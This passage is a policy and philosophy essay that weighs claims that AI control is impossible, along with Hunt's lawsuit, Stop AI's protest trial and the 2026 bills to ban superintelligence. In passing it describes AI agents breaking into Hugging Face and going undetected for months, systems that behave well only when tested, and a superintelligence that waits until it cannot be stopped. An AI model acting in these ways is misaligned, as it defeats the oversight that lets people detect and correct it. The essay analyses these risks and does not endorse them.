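Premise 4 is the most interesting part of Hunt's argument, but it goes wrong by treating two kinds of probabilistic safety alike. One kind is like a fence with a small hole in it. An AI that wants to get out will look for the hole, so the hole's small size offers little protection. The other kind is a method with, say, a 99% chance of producing an AI that has no wish to get out. In the 99 cases out of 100 where the method works, the AI isn't looking for a hole. The remaining case may well be fatal, and 1% is an appalling risk of extinction, but greater intelligence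 does not raise that risk to 100%. Hunt's premise is convincing about containing a hostile superintelligence, but much less convincing about the chance of building one that is not hostile.

Hunt's conclusion also doesn't fit his premises. He writes that the control problem has no solution, yet he asks for a pause that would end after a debate. A debate could lead to a permanent ban or to a decision to accept the risk, but not to a solution.

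### Leike's reply and the one or two per cent

Hunt put his demand for near-perfect safety to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, that solutions are either "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI began improving itself explosively before anyone had strong solutions, Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer.

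Leike is right that engineering has no perfect solutions, but he gave Hunt no number for "good enough" and did not say who would set it. That omission looked worse after Leike left OpenAI and wrote publicly in May 2024 that its safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A company that sets its own safety standard can lower it under commercial pressure. That is an argument for outside regulation, though, whether or not perfect safety is possible.

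In the essay, Yampolskiy was less pessimistic than Hunt. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which he considered better than nothing. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

Neither man derived his numbers from anything, though a 98% chance of failure would be a reason not to build. The estimates matter for premise 5, the claim in the essay's title that safety research enables the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and that research raises the chance of a good result from 1% to 2%. The overall risk of catastrophe falls from 49.5% to 49%. If the same research reassured companies enough to raise the chance of building by slightly more than half a percentage point, the benefit would vanish. But if research raised the chance of a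 good result from 50% to 90%, the overall risk would fall even if the reassurance made building certain. Hunt's complaint about safety research is therefore strong only if the research is nearly useless, which is disputed.

### Whether small flaws add up to certain failure

Yampolskiy told his April 2026 interviewers that a superintelligence would have to make "zero mistakes", because one mistake could be the last. A standard formula shows why low error rates might not help. If a system fails with probability *p* at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *N* decisions is

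1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *p* is one in a million, this comes to 63% after a million decisions and 99.995% after ten million. To keep the total down to 1% over ten million decisions, *p* would have to be about one in a billion, so low that ordinary testing could hardly confirm it.

The arithmetic is correct, and software with millions of users can make ten million decisions quickly. But the formula holds only if failures are independent, and AI failures often share a cause. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that training has left a fault that makes the system fail every time, and that without the fault it never fails. Each decision still has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, but the chance of at least one failure also stays at one in a million, however many decisions the system makes. In general, if each decision fails with probability *p* and nothing else is known, the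 chance of at least one failure in *N* decisions can be anywhere from *p* to *Np* (or 1, if *Np* is larger). For a million decisions at one in a million, the range is from one in a million to certainty.

Yampolskiy pointed out in the September interview that AI agents are often copies of one model. A fault the copies share makes at least one failure less likely than the formula implies, but it also means that many copies may fail together, including any that were supposed to catch the others' mistakes.

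The formula also assumes that *p* never changes, but *p* may fall if operators learn from failures. If a system has a 1% chance of failure in its first year and that chance halves every year, its total risk over all time is below 2%, because 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on never exceeds 2%. If failures are independent, eventual failure is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity or one of them reaches 100%. Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise because he thinks systems become less predictable as they become more capable. He may be right, but his conclusion then comes from that forecast rather than from the compounding.

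The most consequential assumption people make when they use this calculation to predict extinction is that every failure is a catastrophe. If only a fraction *c* of failures is unrecoverable, the chance of catastrophe becomes 1 − (1 − *cp*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With *p* at one in a million and *c* at one in a thousand, ten million decisions carry a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of near certainty. After a billion decisions the risk is 63%, so a small *c* delays the danger but does not make a constant risk safe. Air travel shows why severity matters. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a fatal crash somewhere is close to certain, but people fly anyway because no crash kills everyone.

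In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yampolskiy thinks the break-in confirmed his 2012 prediction that AI would escape confinement. It was a serious failure of control, but people survived and investigated it. He worries more about what nobody has found, since the agents' misbehaviour had gone unnoticed for months. His worry is fair, because an operator can learn only from failures that somebody detects.

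This arithmetic does not describe a superintelligence that chooses when to fail. Such a system might behave perfectly for a billion decisions and then act once it could no longer be stopped. Its clean record would give no useful estimate of *p*, and the number of decisions would hardly matter. Hunt fears this kind of system, an AI that exploits any tiny hole, and the compounding formula is not evidence for or against that fear.

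### The precautionary principle

In their 2023 essay for Nautilus, Yampolskiy and Hunt give a moral reason for refusing probabilistic safety. They appeal to a version of the precautionary principle that requires positive proof of safety before anyone uses a new technology. They write that companies should have to show that their products are safe, rather than the public having to show that the products are dangerous.

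This is a strong version of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government can follow it by taking precautions before the evidence is complete. The Nautilus version forbids an activity until it is proven safe, and Yampolskiy and Hunt argue that superintelligence can never be proven safe. Together, these claims amount to a permanent ban, although the essay asks for a pause.

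The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered the best-known defence of strong precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin would be absurd as a general rule because it would keep people from ever crossing a road. Following John Rawls, Gardiner defends it only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out purely imagined disasters.

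Superintelligence fits these conditions fairly well. Extinction is unacceptable, and the wide spread between one in fifty and two in a trillion suggests that nobody has reliable odds. Yampolskiy's view of narrow AI helps with the condition about gains, because if specialised tools can cure diseases one at a time, people give up less by forgoing superintelligence. The condition fails for anyone who thinks that only general systems could deliver those cures, or for someone dying of a disease that a narrow tool would cure too late. Maximin also requires the halt to have a tolerable worst case, which is doubtful if one country might build superintelligence in secret while others comply.

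Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made the main case against the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that its strong form forbids everything, including both regulation and inaction, because every option carries risks. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The Nautilus rule is open to this objection. Yampolskiy himself says that a controllable superintelligence would trivially solve climate change, so someone worried about the climate could demand proof that halting AI is safe, and nobody could supply that proof either.

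Sunstein did not reject all precaution, however. He proposed a narrower principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities, and it also considers the downsides of acting. He and Gardiner are therefore closer on extinction than their general disagreement suggests. Both would take Yampolskiy's and Hunt's fears seriously, and both would ask about the downsides of a halt. Either position would need only a realistic threat and deep uncertainty, not a proof that control is impossible.

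The Nautilus rule also has a practical problem because it concerns real-world deployment. Yampolskiy now warns that a system may be dangerous while its developers are still testing it, and could escape before anyone decides whether to release it. If so, a safety requirement at release would come too late, and regulators would have to act before training.

### Hunt's suit against OpenAI

Hunt tried to write the precautionary principle into Hawaii law and to create a state Office of AI Safety, but the bills failed early in the legislature. On May 6, 2025, he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. He asked the court to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it could demonstrate adequate safety measures.

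In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt stressed that he was not seeking a permanent ban. He wanted a pause until OpenAI put in place safeguards that included:

- restoring its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research
- following the safety framework in its own publication "Planning for AGI and Beyond"
- reforming its governance to bring back meaningful oversight
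- preventing the use of its products to manipulate democratic processes
- protecting Hawaii's cultural and natural resources.

The commitment to 20% is hard to reconcile with Hunt's earlier writing. When OpenAI first promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on solving alignment within four years, Hunt and Yampolskiy wrote in Nautilus that the effort could not succeed because the problem had no solution. In Scientific American, Hunt went further and argued that leaky safety measures enable irresponsible development. By that reasoning, winning the suit would have made things worse, because OpenAI could have resumed business with a court's approval without having solved alignment.

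Hunt had reasons to ask for less than his theory implied. A judge can more easily hold a company to its own promises than rule on whether superintelligence is controllable, and the Nautilus essay conceded that "safer AI is better than unfettered AI". But the suit assumes that a company can improve safety to an acceptable level, which is much closer to Leike's view than to the claim that no solution exists.

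According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that his complaints raised policy questions that a court could not settle.

On September 17, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) because Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs before a federal court can hear a case. The judge found that the harms he described, such as lost jobs, disrupted tourism and misused Hawaiian culture, were speculative and would affect him no differently from other residents. His expertise in AI safety did not count as a stake. An order against OpenAI alone would not have removed the danger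 either, because other companies could have kept offering similar systems in Hawaii. The judge also cited an earlier decision in which another judge told people suing over AI's risks to humanity that a court is not a town hall meeting.

The judge did not decide whether OpenAI's products were safe or whether anyone could make them safe. But the rules on standing conflict with the precautionary principle. To get an order against future harm, a plaintiff must show that the injury is "certainly impending", whereas under the precautionary principle, people should act before they can show that. A proof that AI will certainly cause a catastrophe might meet the standing requirement, but the impossibility theorems don't prove that a catastrophe is certain.

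The court allowed Hunt to amend four of his five claims: public nuisance, design defect, failure to warn and negligent design. It permanently dismissed the fifth because it relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which binds the state, not private companies. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI. The latest step reported in Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) came on October 9, 2025, when the judge told the company to respond.

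## Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban, and the trial of a protester

Hunt's suit was based on the assumption that OpenAI could one day demonstrate adequate safety measures. Stop AI, a nonviolent protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, believes no company ever could, and it wants governments to ban AGI permanently. Its members have chained OpenAI's doors shut, and in August 2026 one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for it. The group also argues from a claim of impossibility, but it doesn't use Turing's or Rice's results.

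### The argument and the demands

In a press release for a July 2025 protest, Stop AI (2025) argued that nobody can have experimental evidence that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever. Because extinction is irrecoverable, the group said, developers bear the burden of proving absolute safety. It concluded that they cannot prove it, so nobody should ever build such a system. In a longer, undated proposal, the group adds that AGI's possible benefits, such as a cure for cancer, do not change this conclusion.

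If the argument works, it supports a permanent ban rather than a moratorium, because waiting would never produce evidence about all future time. On this point, Stop AI is more consistent than Hunt, who asked only for a pause.

The proposal demands much more than a ban on superintelligence. Among other things, Stop AI wants governments to:

- shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy every existing general-purpose model and permanently ban new ones, counting any model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023
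- begin by destroying every neural network that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and then phase out those above 10<sup>12</sup>
- disband companies devoted solely to general-purpose AI, and track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons
- create a US agency whose members must believe that the problem of controlling AGI is impossible to solve
- ban AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and destroy what already exists.

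The lower limit on training is far stricter than the group seems to realise. The proposal compares 10<sup>12</sup> operations to the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But Watson was rated at 80 teraflops, or 80 trillion operations per second, so it could do 10<sup>12</sup> operations in about an eightieth of a second. The limit would outlaw LeNet-5, a network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits. LeNet-5 has about 340,000 connections, and training it with 20 passes over 60,000 images takes roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations. The group accepts that a fast phase-out might cause infrastructure to collapse, but considers that better than extinction.

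An argument about machines smarter than all of humanity does not justify destroying a digit reader or GPT-4. Stop AI connects the two by claiming that general-purpose models could lead to AI that automates AI research, and from there quickly to superintelligence. The case for destroying existing models depends on that forecast. The ban on AI-generated media has separate reasons, including fraud, deepfake pornography and copyright. In KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), Matthew Hall, then the group's interim leader, called for a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, a narrower demand that fits the argument better.

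The belief test for the agency's staff is harder to defend. If somebody found a way to control AGI, the officials responsible for the ban would have been chosen for their conviction that this was impossible.

### What no experiment can show

Stop AI's central claim is an instance of the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume made famous in the eighteenth century. Seeing something happen many times doesn't logically guarantee that it will happen next time. The claim that an AI system will stay safe forever is a prediction about every future moment, so no finite number of safe years can prove it, though a single disaster would refute it.

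A formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how bad this can get. Suppose a system has the same unknown chance of getting through each year safely, independently of other years, and that before the first year every value of that chance seems equally likely. After *n* safe years, the probability that the next *m* years will also be safe is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 99 safe years, the next year has a 99% probability of being safe, but the probability that the next 100 years will all be safe is only 50%. This probability falls towards zero as the future period gets longer, so on these assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero, however long the safety record.

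That conclusion depends on the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails. If someone instead starts by giving "never fails" a 50% chance and spreads the other 50% evenly as before, then after 99 safe years the probability of "never fails" rises to 99%. The same record therefore supports an answer of zero or 99%, depending on the starting assumption, and the reason for choosing one assumption over the other has to come from outside the record, such as from understanding how the system works. Stop AI is therefore right that experiments can't prove permanent safety, but wrong that there can be no experimental evidence for it.

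For AI, the evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. As Santos-Grueiro points out about behavioural tests, a system that can tell when people are testing it may behave well only then. Remmelt Ellen, a Stop AI organiser in 2024, gives the simpler reason that nobody can run safety experiments on AGI before it exists. Developers can test weaker systems, but they must then assume that the results carry over to AGI.

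This limit does not come from computation. Even an impossible device that answered every halting question correctly could reveal what an AI's code would do with any specified input, but not what inputs the world will supply over the next thousand years or whether the hardware will keep working as its designers expect. Similarly, no load test can show that a bridge will stand forever, though a bridge runs no program. Faster computers or better checking programs would not remove this limit, but developers cannot be blamed for failing to prove permanent safety when bridge builders cannot prove it either.

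### Whether anything is safe forever

No technology meets the standard in Stop AI's press release. Aviation regulators ask makers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators have perhaps come closest to "forever" in the US standard for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. That standard limits radiation doses for a long but finite period, a million years, and engineers would have to use models to show compliance because nobody can run an experiment that long.

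A permanent ban would not meet the standard either. No experiment can show that every government will enforce it forever, or that people will survive without whatever AI might have done for them. Stop AI's plan for achieving a ban relies on a finding that nonviolent movements usually succeed once 3.5% of a population takes an active part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. The research concerned campaigns to overthrow governments, and Stop AI cites it only to show how powerful peaceful protest can be. The group would start in the United States, then help people in China and Russia resist their governments if those governments kept developing AI.

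The group's best reply is that extinction cannot be undone. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by investigating crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate an accident that killed everyone. This is a good reason to demand, before anyone builds a superintelligence, much stronger evidence of safety than we demand for an aircraft.

The irreversibility of extinction does not justify demanding certainty, because a rule that forbids even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would forbid almost anything with a conceivable path to disaster. To justify destroying every general-purpose model, even if infrastructure collapses as a result, Stop AI needs to show that extinction is reasonably likely. Its press release claims that 2,778 AI researchers put the chance at 19% in a survey, but this overstates the result. The figure is the mean answer to one version of the question, which only some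 of the researchers received, and the median was 10%. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. A 10% chance would still be a very strong reason for caution, and it supports the group's case far better than the absence of a proof does.

In October 2024 the group had made a much stronger claim, that AGI had a greater than 99% chance of causing extinction, the same figure Yampolskiy gives. Its reason was that nobody could prove that an AGI would never want something fatal to people. The conclusion doesn't follow, just as being unable to prove that a coin will land heads doesn't make tails almost certain. Ellen conceded at the time that the argument in his colleague's text had a gap, and offered a separate argument to fill it.

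### Ellen and Landry's argument that AGI converges on extinction

Ellen took the argument from Forrest Landry, a philosopher he works with. It does not say merely that safety is unproven. It predicts that AGI, if it lasts, will end human life whatever its makers intended and whatever the AGI itself wants. The main steps are these:

1. AGI consists of hardware and code that need different conditions from human bodies. Making and maintaining hardware involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill people.
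2. The components vary, because the code keeps learning and factories never make two parts exactly alike.
3. Variants that are better at getting themselves maintained and copied become more common. Over time, the whole population of components comes to serve its own growing needs.
4. No control system can detect and correct enough of the resulting effects, because it would have to keep track of interactions more complex than itself.
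5. The environment therefore drifts towards conditions in which people cannot live.

The argument deserves more attention than the coin-toss mistake because it at least describes a mechanism. Step 3 is ordinary natural selection, which requires no malice or plan. Step 4 introduces the impossibility claim. Landry has been working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of this step, which concerns how finely an AGI's lethal outputs are mixed among its harmless ones. If they lie in separate regions, a simple controller can keep the AGI away from the lethal region. If they are scrambled together, as in a cryptographic hash, where a tiny change in the input alters the whole output, no controller simpler than the AGI could tell them apart.

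On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, one critic accused Ellen of claiming a full mathematical proof that safe AI is impossible. Ellen denied this, saying he had claimed that Landry reasoned in a formal notation that was not mathematics. He had since replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning" because readers took "proof" to mean mathematics. The critic also cited Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who had read part of the work and thought that scientists would probably consider it crankery. Ellen objected that Christiano had misread one conclusion and then dismissed the entire project. He reasonably asked people to examine the steps of the argument instead of counting authorities, and the critic then did so.

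The critic first asked why failures should build up. Semiconductor factories have small failures all the time, but people and machines correct them before they accumulate and kill everyone inside. Ellen replied that factories also depend on people. If too many workers died, the rest would leave, and production would stop. An AGI that ran its own mines, power plants and factories wouldn't depend on people, so only its control systems would protect them. This is the best part of his case, but it shows only that one safeguard would disappear, not that the remaining ones must fail.

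The second criticism concerned selection. Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, has also warned that evolution could favour selfish AI, but he lists ways to counter the pressure, such as designing AI systems' motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation. The critic doubted that anyone could reach 99% confidence from an evolutionary argument, because respected scientists have often got such arguments wrong. Step 3 looks weaker for software than for animals. A computer can check that a copy is identical to the original and reject it if not, which removes accidental variation in the code. That does not help with a system that keeps learning after people deploy it. Human bodies show that competition can be suppressed for a long time but not always permanently, since they restrain their own cells for decades and some still develop cancer.

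Ellen himself writes that failures would build up at "some unknown rate", which is the argument's most serious gap for policy. The argument is consistent with extinction after ten years or after ten million, but it would be an emergency only in the first case.

Ellen compares the situation to the CAP theorem, under which a data store spread over several computers cannot stay both consistent and available when the connections between them fail. He says computer scientists resisted the idea and then had to accept it. But they had a proof, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch published in 2002. The critic expected Landry and Sandberg to arrive at something like Rice's theorem, true but only slightly relevant to real AI because its assumptions are too strong. Even a proof about the model would not show whether real AGI resembles it.

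### The blockade and the necessity defence

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026) gives the prosecution's account of what followed. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. When they refused to move, the police cited them and cut the chain.

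One of the protesters, Kaufmyn, had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. The District Attorney charged her with four misdemeanours, which were interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. She planned to plead necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Stop AI had announced the same defence for its 2024 blockades, arguing that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

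In California, a defendant who pleads necessity has to show, among other things, that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. "Safe forever" fits these conditions poorly because it concerns all future time, while the defence requires an emergency now. According to the group's proposal, AGI could arrive within a year or two, but Ellen, writing in 2024, thought that AGI within a year made no sense. He expected the defendants to testify about more immediate harms as well as extinction. Kaufmyn, speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, later mentioned surveillance, lost jobs and suicides along with the danger that AI "may kill all of us".

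The defence also wanted to question Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". A member of the defence team served him with a subpoena, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. A court quashed it in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). When the trial opened, Kaufmyn still did not know whether she could use the necessity defence, but she hoped to reissue the subpoena if it was allowed. Altman's testimony might have helped to show that her fear was reasonable, but it would have done little to show that she needed to chain a door.

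### The verdict

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, and the District Attorney announced the result on June 9, 2026. The judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues, as her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, explained in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The ruling did not address the danger of AI. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day served counted as two. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

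It is less clear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions a ruling on it. But Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, so the jury probably heard something about the risk. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the jurors were not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law. Most likely they considered the defence and rejected it, but a judge can also admit an expert for another purpose, such as explaining what a defendant believed, and then tell jurors not to consider necessity. Begert's grounds, whichever way he ruled, remain unknown.

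If the jurors did consider the defence, they could have rejected it on either of two grounds without deciding anything about superintelligence or doubting any of Russell's testimony. The police had offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative a few feet away, and locking one door on a Saturday could hardly have prevented extinction. In its press release, Stop AI put the burden of proof on developers to show that AI is safe, but in court Kaufmyn had to prove that her crime was necessary. Her failure to do so is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's work is safe.

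District Attorney Brooke Jenkins took the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters are allowed to endanger public safety to achieve their goals. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and made her disappointed in humans.

An acquittal would also have proved little about AI. Ellen had hoped that winning with the necessity defence might let activists keep blocking AI offices, but a trial court's acquittal does not bind other courts. The police could still have removed the protesters, and OpenAI could have sued them.

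Kaufmyn now wants the group to put more pressure on legislators, who she thinks need to stop the companies. She said this to about 20 people outside City Hall. Other opponents of superintelligence have gone back to the civil courts, where several nonprofits filed a suit in November 2026.

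## Bills and lawsuits to prohibit superintelligence in 2026

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would do much of what Kaufmyn wants. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Both would prohibit superintelligence with no end date. The sponsors argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, but they don't cite Turing or Rice. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November argue much the same. Because this argument is about what people know now, it supports a moratorium much better than a permanent ban.

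### The American bill

The American bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and would also impose a temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

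The pause would apply to systems that take 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations to train, the same threshold at which Stop AI would destroy models. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on September 3, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break these rules. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

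The pause avoids the problem of undecidability because a regulator can count the operations in a training run without predicting what the finished program will do. Enforcing the ban would require judging whether a system could disempower humanity. That depends on the system's behaviour, and no test can settle it for every system, so the department would need a rule for doubtful cases.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong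 if a single trait makes a system illegal. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department, and according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. On that reading, a company could fix an offending model and keep it.

The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar released the text on September 23. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It was still a proposal when Reason criticised it in mid-November.

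### Whether the American ban covers AGI

The September 3 summary plainly covered AGI, because it defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by the nonprofits' lawyers Platkin, Harrow and Whitmer, describes AGI in almost the same words, as AI that "meets or exceeds" human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains.

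The later text covers only systems that beat people, so an AGI exactly level with them would be legal. In practice this exemption is narrow, because an AI as good as the average professional in every field would beat the average person in almost all of them. The result also depends on how one counts tasks. A system that beat people at 51 tasks out of 100 and failed at the other 49 would be illegal, while one that equalled them at all 100 would be legal until it improved slightly.

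The second definition would probably also cover most systems that people would call AGI. One human-level hacker can't disempower humanity, but a company can run thousands of copies of a human-level AI at once, and together they might. Sanders and Casar could defend that breadth by pointing out that OpenAI's agents escaped control in July without being superintelligent, but they would then be arguing for a ban on much more than the bill's title suggests.

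### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence. A system that could do this by hacking alone would count even if it did everything else badly, while an AGI would count only if it posed the same danger.

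Anyone who intentionally developed, deployed or operated such a system would commit a crime, and so would anyone who recklessly risked developing one. To establish recklessness, the draft relies on four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

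If someone's work materially improved one of these skills in an AI, the court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help produce a superintelligence. The prosecution would not have to prove that the finished system could have overpowered the police, but it would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

The draft also makes it a crime to automate AI research, meaning to let AI systems carry out much of the work without a person approving each stage. Both this and developing superintelligence carry a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the destruction of the models and equipment involved. The drafting is rough in places; for example, the provision that sets the fine for ignoring safety precautions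 cites the wrong subsection, one that places a duty only on the minister.

Sobel introduced the bill on September 8. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed a motion on artificial superintelligence for that day under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government had already declined to do so. Parliament set the second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for November 13.

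### When each prohibition would end

Two earlier proposals include conditions for ending a halt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international moratorium, and Großmann quotes its 2026 call to stop development.

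| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| American bill, ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | No condition |
| American bill, pause | Work on systems that take 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations to train | When a new department is fully staffed and has set rules |
| British bill | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | No condition |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | On broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
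| MIRI | Development towards superintelligence | "For as long as necessary", until somebody solves alignment |

Sanders knew about the Statement's two conditions when he proposed a ban without either. His office had quoted both six months earlier, in a March 2026 draft of a bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

The Statement's conditions do not require a guarantee of safety. Scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe enough while accepting that nobody could prove it, so the Statement is compatible with all the impossibility results and even with Leike's "good enough". Its weakness is that scientific consensus is hard to measure, especially when companies employ many of the experts. The Statement also requires public support, which is a separate condition because the public could still refuse even if every scientist were satisfied.

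MIRI's condition is purely technical, and stricter. If alignment has no solution, MIRI's moratorium never ends.

The American pause has the oddest condition for ending, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has learned to control AI. The department could hire its staff and write its rules in a year without any progress on alignment. A hostile Congress could also prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. The department would consider safety later, when it reviewed each system, and the outcome would depend on what its rules required.

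The British draft makes no exception for a developer who solves the control problem. It is no defence that the work was meant to benefit people or that it followed a voluntary safety code. When a court considers recklessness, it counts extra precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence, but not those meant to make one safe. The word "can" in the definition might allow a narrow exception, since a lawyer could argue that a system proven never to attack the authorities, whoever asked it to, cannot damage national security. But the definition's emphasis on capabilities suggests otherwise.

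A moratorium with a clear condition lets developers resume once they meet it, whereas under a permanent ban they must first persuade Congress or Parliament to repeal it, however good their evidence. Developers would also have less reason to fund research on control under a permanent ban, because success would not by itself restore their right to build.

### "Nobody knows how" and "nobody ever could"

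Introducing his bill, Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. That may well be true, but it does not claim that control is impossible. In 1850, nobody knew how to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, or how to prove Fermat's last theorem, though both problems were centuries old. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the construction was impossible, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994.

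In his PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel limits his argument to the present, writing that nobody will control a superintelligence built with anything resembling "today's technical methods". MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares limit their prediction of extinction in much the same way in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sobel also cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet, which is an argument for a moratorium.

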